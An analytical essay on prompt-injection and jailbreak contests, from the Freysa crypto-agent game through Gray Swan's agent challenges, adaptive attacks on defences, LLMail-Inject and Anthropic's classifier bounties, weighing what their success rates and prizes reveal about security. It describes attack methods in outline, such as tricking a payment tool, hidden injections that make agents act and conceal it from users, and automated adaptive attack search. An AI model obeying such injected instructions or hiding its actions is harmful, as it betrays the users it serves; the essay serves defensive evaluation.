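Freysa's developers launched it on 22 November 2024 as a language model that controlled a pool of ether. Its instructions were never to release the money, and players paid to send it messages that might make it do so anyway. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to $4,500. The developers added 70% of each fee to the pool, which started at $3,000 according to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the game's code.

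About a week later, the 482nd message won the whole pool, worth $47,316. The winner persuaded the model that its tool for paying out money was for receiving it. In all, 195 people had played.

Players paid in ether and the winner received 13.19 ether, so dollar figures vary with the exchange rate. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, values the prize at about $45,000 and the last message at $444.36, though the pricing rule alone gives about $420 for that message. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* reports an average fee of $418.93, but the rule implies an average of only about $110, so the reported figure must be close to the final fee.

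### What the fee hides

A player who cares only about money will send a message if its chance of success, multiplied by the pool, exceeds the fee. For the first message, the chance has to exceed 10/3,000, or 0.33%. When the fee has risen to f, earlier players have paid (f − 10)/0.0078 in total, and 70% of that is in the pool. The break-even chance is therefore

f/(3,000 + 0.7 × (f − 10)/0.0078).

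As the fee f grows, its ratio to the pool approaches 0.0078/0.7, or about 1.1%. At the end of the game, the fee was about $449 and the pool was $47,316, a ratio of 0.95%.

An attack that works one time in 1,000 was therefore never worth trying in this game. At the start it would have won $3 on average for a $10 fee, and at the end $47 for a $449 fee. The same attack could be very profitable outside the game, because a criminal who can send prompt injections by email pays almost nothing for each one. If a success earns $1,000, the criminal makes about $1 per email on average. Even if Freysa had survived, its survival would have been little evidence of security against such attacks.

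The limit on fees would eventually have made less reliable attacks worthwhile. The fee would have reached $4,500 at message 788 and stopped rising, while each later message would still have added $3,150 to the pool. By message 1,500 the pool would have held about $2.65 million, and an attempt would have needed only a 0.17% chance of success to break even.

But the rules also changed after 1,500 attempts without a winner. A timer would start, and the game would end if nobody sent a message for an hour. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* explains that each game generally gave the last sender a larger share of the pool if time ran out. Some players would then have paid to send the last message rather than to break the agent, so counting their messages as attacks would have made the agent look better tested than it was.

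Even a complete count of genuine attacks gives only a rough measure of security. If each message independently had the same chance of success, 481 failures followed by one success would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any chance from 0.005% to 0.76%, a range of about 150-fold.

The count also leaves out attacks tested privately. Freysa's developers had published its instructions and code, so anyone could test attacks on a private copy, although SourcePulse notes that the developers did not specify the exact model. A player who tried 1,000 attacks privately and paid to send only the best would be recorded as making one attempt. If that attack worked half the time, a $449 fee would not deter them, because the expected prize would be over $23,000. The fee mainly keeps out people who have not tested their attacks, and cheap automated attacks that rely on many tries.

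### Who can expect to profit

Freysa's players could not all expect to gain. If someone wins, they receive $3,000 plus 70% of all fees, so players as a group come out ahead only if total fees are below $10,000. Fees pass that level after about 280 messages. This assumes that the other 30% never returns to players. The Decoder reports that the developer received it, but in answers that the developers passed to The Block, the agent said half went back to players and half to future games. In that case, the group still starts to lose after about 360 messages. Anyone who played later must have expected to do better than the average player, enjoyed the game or misjudged the odds.

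Freysa's organisers put up the first $3,000, but other players supplied most of the prize. The blockchain software company Nethermind designed *Teeception* (2024), a game in which the defender has more to lose. Anyone can write an agent's instructions and stake a bounty on them. Attackers pay a fee for each attempt, and the first to succeed takes the bounty. The defender earns 20% of the fees while the agent is unbroken, and recovers the bounty if the agent survives until a deadline. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to stop even the operator from taking the money.

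Let f be the fee, B the stake and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the simplest model, the fees don't enlarge the prize, so the attacker expects qB − f from an attempt and the defender expects 0.2f − qB. Hence

- attackers profit if q > f/B
- defenders profit if q < 0.2f/B.

With a stake of $1,000 and a fee of $10, attackers profit on average only if an attempt has more than a 1% chance of success, and defenders only if the chance is below 0.2%. At 0.5%, each attempt costs the attacker $5 and the defender $3 on average, and the combined $8 leaves the game. Both sides can expect to profit only if the attacker's estimate of the chance is more than five times the defender's. Otherwise, at least one of them must be playing for pleasure, reputation or practice.

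Nethermind does not say in its description who receives the other 80% of the fees. It may go into the prize, as it does in tournaments on InjectMe, a similar platform. According to InjectMe's HackQuest entry, 80% goes to the prize, 10% to the defender and 10% to the platform. If Teeception works this way and a surviving defender keeps the enlarged prize, no money leaves the game. If P is the prize just before the last attempt, the attacker needs q to exceed f/P, and the defender needs q to be below roughly the same number. A small disagreement about q is enough to make both willing to play, although they can't both be right.

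A defender's stake is better evidence of an agent's security than a claim with no money behind it. Anyone who stakes $1,000 to earn $2 per attempt, and wants to make a profit, presumably believes that each attempt has less than a 0.2% chance of succeeding. Unlike the maker of a jailbroken model, the defender also loses money if that belief is wrong. But defenders who can choose the fee can make a weak agent look strong. If an attempt costs $500 and the prize is $1,000, nobody who expects to succeed less than half the time has a financial reason to try. An agent's survival is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ratio of fee to prize. In another game, Ace of AI, the fee is always 1% of the pool, so an attacker breaks even with a 1% chance of success.

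Nethermind planned to show every attempt on Twitter, which would let attackers learn from other people's failures without paying. With a fixed fee, an attacker might do best to wait and watch, though someone else could win first. Freysa's rising price made waiting more expensive.

Teeception seems to have had little use. Its code last changed in June 2025, when Nethermind still described the website as 70% complete and the browser extension as 85% complete. The project page describes leaderboards but lists no attacks or payouts.

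### Rewards paid in tokens

Sui Sentinel, later renamed Red Sentinel, charges attackers a fee for each attempt. Half of the fee goes to the prize, 40% to the defender and 10% to the platform. Several language models vote on whether an attack succeeded, according to Red Sentinel's *Gamified AI Red-Teaming with Cryptographic Proof*. A defender whose agent withstands every attack for 14 days can withdraw the prize. The platform launched on the Sui blockchain in February 2026, according to its investor presentation, *The Crowdsourced AI Red Teaming platform on Sui*.

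If these were the only payments, attackers and defenders who agreed about q still couldn't both profit, because the platform takes its 10%. But defenders also receive the platform's own tokens, in proportion to the size of the prize. Suppose the tokens earned between one attempt and the next are worth a fraction τ of the prize. On the last attempt before the deadline, the defender's condition is then roughly

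q < 0.9f/P + τ.

With a $10 fee, a $1,000 prize and tokens worth 0.5% of the prize, the defender can tolerate up to a 1.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Attackers profit above 1%, so with the tokens both sides expect to gain between 1% and 1.4%. The extra money comes from whoever buys the tokens, and it disappears if nobody wants them.

The tokens may not reward good defence. Sui Sentinel's *Deploy Your Sentinel* lists time online and successful defences among the conditions for rewards, and a defeat pauses rewards. A defender could accumulate successful defences by attacking their own agent with messages that have no chance of working. The defender would immediately get back 40% of each fee, and another 50% would go into a prize that the defender recovers if the agent survives, so the net cost would be 10%. At the minimum fee of 0.1 SUI (the blockchain's currency), 1,000 sham attacks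 would cost about 10 SUI plus transaction charges. The main risk to the defender is that the larger prize might attract real attackers.

Red Sentinel attaches a cryptographic proof to each result. The proof can show that a message reached the stated agent and that the stated judges rejected it, but not that the sender was trying to win. Red Sentinel lists collusion among its risks and warns that surviving does not imply "absolute security".

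The platform also offers defenders ready-made instructions, though Sui Sentinel's *Sentinel Instructions Templates* warns that no defence is perfect. If many defenders use the same template, an attack that beats one agent may beat the others too. Automated attackers could find such attacks quickly, and an add-on listed on skills.sh already lets AI agents with their own money enter the game for the same fee as everyone else.

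### Did the defences improve?

Freysa's developers ran two more games soon after the first, and players won both. In 2026 a company called Stormrae ran a much larger game, King Arthur, on the Solana blockchain.

| Game | Highest fee | Share of fees added to prize | Messages | Prize money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, Act I | $4,500 | 70% | 482 | $47,316 |
| Freysa, Act II | $20 | 70% | Not reported | $12,920 |
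| Freysa, Act III | $200 | 80% | Not reported | $20,843 |
| King Arthur | Not reported | 70% | 64,526 | Over $28,000 to five winners |

The agent told The Block that its systems "naturally become more resistant to manipulation", but the results don't support this. Act II set much the same task as Act I, and The Block reports that the winner succeeded in a similar way. This suggests that the developers had not blocked all attacks similar to the first winning message.

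The second agent may still have survived more messages than the first. With a $20 limit on fees, each message added at most $14 to the prize, so if the pool again started at $3,000, players must have sent roughly 700 messages or more. But people probably prepare a $20 message less carefully than a $400 one. The lower limit also meant that, by the end, a message needed only about a 0.15% chance of winning to break even, so less reliable attacks were worth trying.

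Act III does not help measure progress, because players had to make the agent say "I love you" within five messages. The developers hid the agent's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. In two later games, players wrote a guide to internet memes and entries for an encyclopedia. Both games awarded prizes by score, and the agent had no rule to protect.

Attackers had a lower success rate against King Arthur than in Freysa's first game, but this is weak evidence that anyone had learned to build a better defence. Stormrae (2026) counted 14,959 participants and five successful attacks, or one success in about 12,900 messages, compared with one in 482 for Freysa's first game. These are the company's own figures, from a press release. If the prize came entirely from players' purchases, they spent about $40,000, or 62 cents per message, compared with an average of about $110 for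 Freysa. Cheap messages let people try many unlikely attacks, but also attract people who are only curious. The two games also used different agents and rules.

To show that an agent had become more secure, the organisers would have to repair it after a defeat and test it again with the same fee and prize, using both the old attacks and new adaptive ones. None seems to have published such a test. For its next challenge, Stormrae announced a new agent, Merlin, rather than a repaired King Arthur.

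The games also compete for attacks with the same buyers as bug bounties do, and they charge honest attackers a fee that criminals don't pay. An attack that works on many agents built on the same model could be worth far more than $47,000 to a thief.

A more promising defence is to take the final decision away from the model. *APort Vault* (2026) reports that nobody in its sponsored-prize contest broke the top level, where a separate authorisation layer checked payments. Freysa's developers could have protected their pool completely by leaving out the tool that released it, but the game depended on that tool. A useful payment agent also has to be able to send money, so its owner must decide in advance which payments to allow.

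## Public contests to break language models and agents

Freysa's players paid for each attempt. Since late 2024, companies and governments have organised larger public contests in which attempts are free and sponsors provide any prizes. As in Freysa's games, the organisers record both failed and successful attempts.

### Two contests against agents

The largest contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a website owned by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sponsored $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes 44 simulated jobs for agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. In one job, entrants had to make an agent working as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts,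 of which over 62,000 succeeded. Entrants eventually made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had listed.

Entrants could type an attack into the chat or hide it in material the agent would read. Hidden attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and typed ones in 5.7%. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% success rate per attempt (62,000 out of 1.8 million), presumably because a session can include several attempts.

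Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, entrants had to write their attacks by hand. Each successful attack earned an equal share of $45,000, and most of the remaining prize money went to the people who broke the most models in the most ways. Another $10,000 rewarded people who found harmless requests that an agent refused, which matters because an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless. The sponsors paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack.

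Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's robustness and its size, its capability or the amount of computation it used to answer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break. Developers therefore cannot expect prompt injection to disappear just because models become larger or more capable.

A second contest on the same website, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, used only hidden attacks. It lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and covered 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and kept it out of its final answer to the user. In one, the attacker had to get an agent checking for urgent email to mark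 a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Capability was again only weakly correlated with robustness, and with 13 models the correlation could be due to chance. Among the three Claude models, however, the more capable ones were harder to break. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect robustness more than capability does.

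### What a rate of 0.5% means

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

At 8.5%, the same calculation gives more than 99.9%.

Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others. Gray Swan also tested Opus 4.5 with a set of especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have succeeded 99% of the time. The results closely match what would happen if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working on 63% of the targets and no chance on the rest, which would produce rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures of easier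 and harder targets would also fit.

The Arena also had easy and hard targets. If entrants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly across the 37 scenarios, the average success rate in the 13 they broke would have been about 1.4%. An attacker making 100 attempts in one of those 13 would then succeed about 76% of the time, compared with about 27% if the scenario were picked at random from all 37. Criminals can learn which targets are easy, so the higher figure is a better guide to the risk from a patient attacker.

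Arena entrants had advantages that most criminals lack. They could read the conversation before the attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround some models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability rather than a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed. Safeguards can lower such rates considerably. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test they reduced the success rate of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%.

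The prizes also give a rough price for an attack. The sponsors paid about 15 cents per attempt, or roughly $30 per success against Opus 4.5 and under $2 per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By Schechter's reasoning, these prices are upper bounds on the cost to break each model, though only under the contest's generous conditions. Many entrants presumably also played for enjoyment or reputation and would have charged more to do the same work as a job.

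### Why attackers did not run out

In the Arena, the total number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If attackers had been using up a short list of weaknesses, we might expect the line to flatten as they ran out. It did not flatten even for the most robust models, so the contest gives no evidence that another three weeks of attacks would have been less productive.

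But nobody repaired the models during the contest, which greatly limits what we can infer from the straight line. Suppose a model has only ten weaknesses and one attempt in 200 hits one of them. After 12,000 attempts, about the number Opus 4.5 received, we would expect about 60 successes, accumulating in a straight line, because an unrepaired weakness works equally well each time. A model with ten million weaknesses and the same chance per attempt would produce the same line. If the developer repaired each weakness as soon as someone used it, the first model would produce ten successes and then no more.

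The organisers removed exact copies of attacks on the same model and scenario, but an attack with a few words changed could still count as new. Rescorla's flat discovery curves for operating systems were stronger evidence of a large stock of undiscovered flaws, because each point represented a different flaw.

Entrants reused ideas. For several models, the rate of successful attacks jumped after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a strategy that worked in many places. One person wrote 63 successful attacks from nearly the same template, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A repair that blocked the whole template would therefore be worth far more than 63 repairs that each blocked one attack, as in Majumdar and Chavan's patch regions.

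Attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the most secure model, were the most likely to transfer to other models. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 such attacks on the rest, where between 44% and 81% of them worked. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who breaks the most secure model can therefore threaten users of its rivals too. An attack reported to one developer's bounty helps the other developers only if they hear about it.

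### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Many companies and researchers offer extra defences to place around a model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but the team broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Earlier tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In their main method, a language model proposes several attacks and a program tries them on the defended system. A second language model scores the results, and the first uses the scores to improve its attacks. Nasr and colleagues also used methods that train the attacking model itself, and ran a contest with more than 500 human entrants and a first prize of $8,000.

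The defences fell into four groups. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some look for attacks in what the model reads or writes, and some rely on a secret check that the attacker is not supposed to know. All four groups failed. For example, attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test but 96% of the time when they were adaptive.

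The table shows results for the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on several models using AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. The ready-made attack comes from AgentDojo. The adaptive search could make up to 800 attempts per task.

| Defence | Ready-made attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed |
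|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

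The ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of tasks. A test using only the ready-made attack would have given that model a perfect score. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

Attack success rates varied more than the headline figure indicates, and stayed below 90% for every defended version of GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would achieve a high rate there too, but they did not test this.

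Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of entrants could try each scenario and the search ran once. Among entrants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

The human contest also shows that comparing success rates can mislead. For one task, entrants succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and in 23.8% with PromptGuard added. A filter that blocks some messages should not make a model easier to break, so the rate probably rose because entrants had learnt from the undefended version or because better entrants chose the defended one.

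### What a buyer can learn from published rates

These failures create the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. If two sellers both advertise filters that stop nearly all of a list of old attacks, a buyer cannot tell which filter would also resist adaptive attacks, so sellers have little reason to pay for that resistance. An independent contest could reveal the difference, but sellers of weak filters have no reason to enter one.

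Buyers of the models also lack comparable figures. VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed about models current in early 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates for each setting, from 0% to 78.6%, and showed how those rates rose over 200 attempts. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores, and Google gave only relative improvements.

More disclosure does not necessarily help a buyer choose. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the results OpenAI published in August 2026 from its own tests of hidden attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic had published shortly before OpenAI's, for the same models on a Gray Swan test.

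| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's average success rate | Success within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three by OpenAI's figures and the easiest to break by Anthropic's. Both sets of figures may be correct, since the attacks, tasks and number of attempts differ. But a customer choosing between Sol and Luna cannot tell which test better resembles the attacks they will face.

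### An email contest with repairs between rounds

Of these contests, LLMail-Inject came closest to a cycle of attack and repair. Researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated email assistant, and entrants sent it emails designed to make it send a message of their choice. The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences and invited a second round of attacks in March and April. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 entrants made 461,640 attempts in all, and that the cash prizes favoured early and difficult successes.

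The assistant ran on either Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, behind various defences. Entrants knew in general how the defences worked but couldn't see the assistant's replies. Fewer than 1% of the first round's emails succeeded completely. About 24,400 emails got the assistant to do exactly what the attacker wanted, and defences detected about 21,400 (88%) of those.

Some defences were much harder to beat than others. Teams that eventually got past a text classifier needed an average of 89 attempts, while those that got past a language model instructed to look for attacks needed 506.

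For the second round, the organisers updated the detectors, added protective instructions and removed special characters from the emails. They also blocked the first round's attacks and paraphrases of them, to stop whole families of attacks. Nobody in that round broke GPT-4o-mini when it had all the defences at once.

The attackers had improved too. One version of the text classifier was later tested on emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool. It caught 68% of those from the first round but only 49% of those from the second. The defenders' success in the second round therefore did not come only from blocking old attacks.

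But Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the two rounds are not directly comparable. They changed many defences at once, so they cannot tell which change helped. The second round was also shorter and had about a quarter as many attempts, or about 3,800 for each combination of task, model and defence. Even if that many independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.08%, which a criminal who can send a million emails could exploit.

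The result conflicts with Nasr and colleagues' finding that adding more detectors does not solve the problem. The feedback attackers received may explain much of the difference. Nasr and colleagues' search used the detector's confidence score from each attempt to improve the next, while LLMail-Inject's entrants learnt only which stages of the attack had succeeded. A criminal who can buy the same filter and test attacks against it privately is closer to the position of Nasr and colleagues' search. LLMail-Inject is a better guide to an attacker who has to send messages to someone else's assistant and guess why they failed.

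### Do newer models resist more?

Developers can also fix a model's weaknesses by training a new model. The fairest way to check whether this works is to give successive models from one developer the same test.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,679 successful Arena attacks, tried again | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% | Gemini 3 Pro, 16% | Entrants had developed 344 of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
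| Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | GPT-5.5, 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% | None reported |
| Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | Claude Mythos 5, 2.6% | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | Different product lines |
| LLMail-Inject attacks, tried again | GPT-4o, 58% | GPT-5, 22.8% | GPT-5 used extended reasoning and received the emails in a more clearly separated form |

The two GPT models offer the closest like-for-like comparison on the Gray Swan test, and they show almost no progress. The two Claude models also show little progress, though both are far more robust than the GPT models. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, scored 5.9% on the same test.

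The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is more impressive. Attacks developed against the older model should work better on it, but that cannot explain the whole change. Even if all 344 attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it and none had worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate of the remaining attacks would have been about 37% on the older model and at most about 18% on the newer one.

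Tests with old attacks still overstate a new model's security. Nobody adapted the Arena attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 Mini's results under Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search show how much adaptation can matter. The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o has the same weakness and is further weakened by differences in setup. Newer models block more old attacks, which is useful against criminals who copy those attacks, but these results don't show how much harder it has become to find a new one.

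Other comparisons are less reliable. Hidden attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the 2025 challenge, while the Arena's overall success rate was 3.2%. But the Arena counted attempts rather than sessions, usually required entrants to hide the harm from the user, and used different models and tasks. Comparing Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts with Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten is also unsafe, because Gray Swan may have used different attacks and targets.

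Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. No results from a later round seem to have appeared yet. If every scenario and model changes, a lower attack success rate could mean better models, harder scenarios or less determined entrants. The organisers could tell these explanations apart by keeping a few old models in each round and letting people develop new attacks on them. If the success rate fell for the new models but not for the old ones, the cause would probably be better models.

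### Contests that also score defenders

Most contests reward only attackers, but in the AgentBeats Security Arena, run by the cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, 22 teams each built both an attacking agent and a defending agent. All the teams used the same small open model, so none could win by having a better one. After about 94,000 battles on ten public scenarios, the organisers ran a final 17,585 battles on 21 scenarios the teams had not seen. Attackers won 1,433 of the final battles, or 8%, according to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*.

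Teams that had prepared too narrowly did worse on the hidden scenarios. One attacking team had written a specialised attack for each type of public scenario, and it fell at least 13 places in the final ranking. Another had used general methods and rose at least 13 places. A defence tuned to a public test could easily be too narrow in the same way, and its seller might advertise the public score in good faith.

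Lambda sorted the winning attacks by their method of persuasion. Four methods accounted for 664 of them, or 46%, and worked across 14 of the 21 scenarios. One was to claim that someone in authority had already approved the request. A defence against these four methods might stop nearly half the winning attacks. But about 9% of winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, often differing by only one word. A developer who blocks one version of an attack may therefore learn little about whether the next version will work.

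This contest does not show whether defenders catch up over time. The defending agents kept no memory between attempts, while the attackers could study the whole battle. Lambda's analysis covers the winning attacks and does not compare early defenders with later ones.

Such contests are also hard to judge. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk about the event, Jain warned that simple automatic judges often count a safe refusal as a successful attack. The organisers avoided this by checking whether a specific harmful value, such as an order 50 times too large, appeared in the agent's output. Contests that rely on a language model to judge the answer may overstate how often attacks succeed.

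### Limiting what an agent may do

Most of the defences in these contests try to stop the model from following instructions in a malicious message. Another kind of defence restricts the agent's actions, so that the message does less harm if the model follows it. In a "plan-then-execute" system such as CaMeL, the agent chooses which tools to use before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks the email assistant to summarise the inbox, the plan might be to read the messages and write a summary. An email that tells the assistant to forward the inbox cannot add that step to the plan, however it is worded.

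Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because most of the attacks in their chosen tasks would have been guaranteed to fail. A guarantee is a much stronger claim than a low success rate, since it does not depend on who attacks or how often. The researchers add that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. For example, an assistant told to "do whatever my manager's email asks" cannot plan its work before reading the email. A fair test would include more tasks like this and count both the attacks stopped and the work the agent can no longer do.

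Limits on an agent's actions can also miss harm that looks like the task. In one Arena scenario, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker has to make it post a one-star review instead. A rule that lets the assistant post reviews would allow both reviews, unless the plan also fixed the rating in advance.

Lambda recommends that agents ask the user to confirm important actions. In most of the Arena's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent hid what it had done, so the agent should not write the confirmation message itself. Ordinary software outside the model would have to show the user the real recipient, amount or rating. Even then, users who see many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

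## What AI developers pay for, and what they exclude

Sponsors of a public contest want to know how often many different models fail. AI developers also run bounties on their own products and decide which failures earn money. Bounties that list AI flaws usually pay for attacks that steal data or hijack agents, but not for jailbreaks. The main exceptions are a few bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer. Anthropic has published detailed results from several of these.

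### A private bounty and a public challenge

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against safeguards the company had not yet released. The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that check what a user asks and what the main model writes, and stop any answer that seems to contain forbidden material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a written list of topics, which forbids, for example, help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry.

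*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a guarded model, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Each had to find a single method that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Payments rose with the number of questions answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

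None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. One report appeared to succeed only because a software error let through some text after a classifier had flagged it. Many of the best reports exploited the grader instead of the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned points incidentally.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. This addresses Schneier's objection that nobody knows how much work goes into cracking contests, but his objection about pay still applies, since $95,000 for 4,700 hours is only about $20 an hour.

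The prototype was also unusable because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the classifiers' thresholds and built them from a smaller model. A version aimed at chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

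From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model. Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. On the third day the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

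Four entrants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic judged one entrant's method to be a universal jailbreak and another's to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have found no universal jailbreak, the same result as the private bounty. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the challenge, so the late successes may be due to the new prizes or to practice.

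### What the repairs achieved

Anthropic ran a second private bounty until 18 May 2025 that paid up to $25,000 for breaking classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the classifiers that people attacked for top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. In the paper's table, a break is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a jailbreak is universal if it got answers to all eight.

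| Version | Testers' queries | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Computing cost relative to the first version | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check of both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
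| Check of the model's internal activity, then a larger one | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the first version, the classifier that checked the answer had no access to the question, and testers exploited this weakness. The second version fixed it by checking each answer together with its question, but cost 50% more to run. The last two versions save money by sending only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check adds almost nothing to running costs because it uses numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. If the first version added about 23.7% to running costs, like the one Sharma and colleagues describe, the final version adds less than 1%.

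The final version refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000, but these refusals are probably not spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' effect on refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemist may be refused much more often than the average user.

The fall in serious breaks is encouraging but not conclusive. At the first version's rate, we would expect 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between versions, and the people attacking the later versions may have been more or less skilled.

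We can use the recorded hours to roughly estimate the cost of breaking the final version. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, we could be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, that is about $72,000 of work, twice the top prize. The four universal jailbreaks against the first version took their finders an average of 27 hours, or about $3,400 at the same rate, though that average excludes the hours of testers who failed.

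Such an estimate applies only to people like the bounty's participants. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result alone would have been badly misleading for that version.

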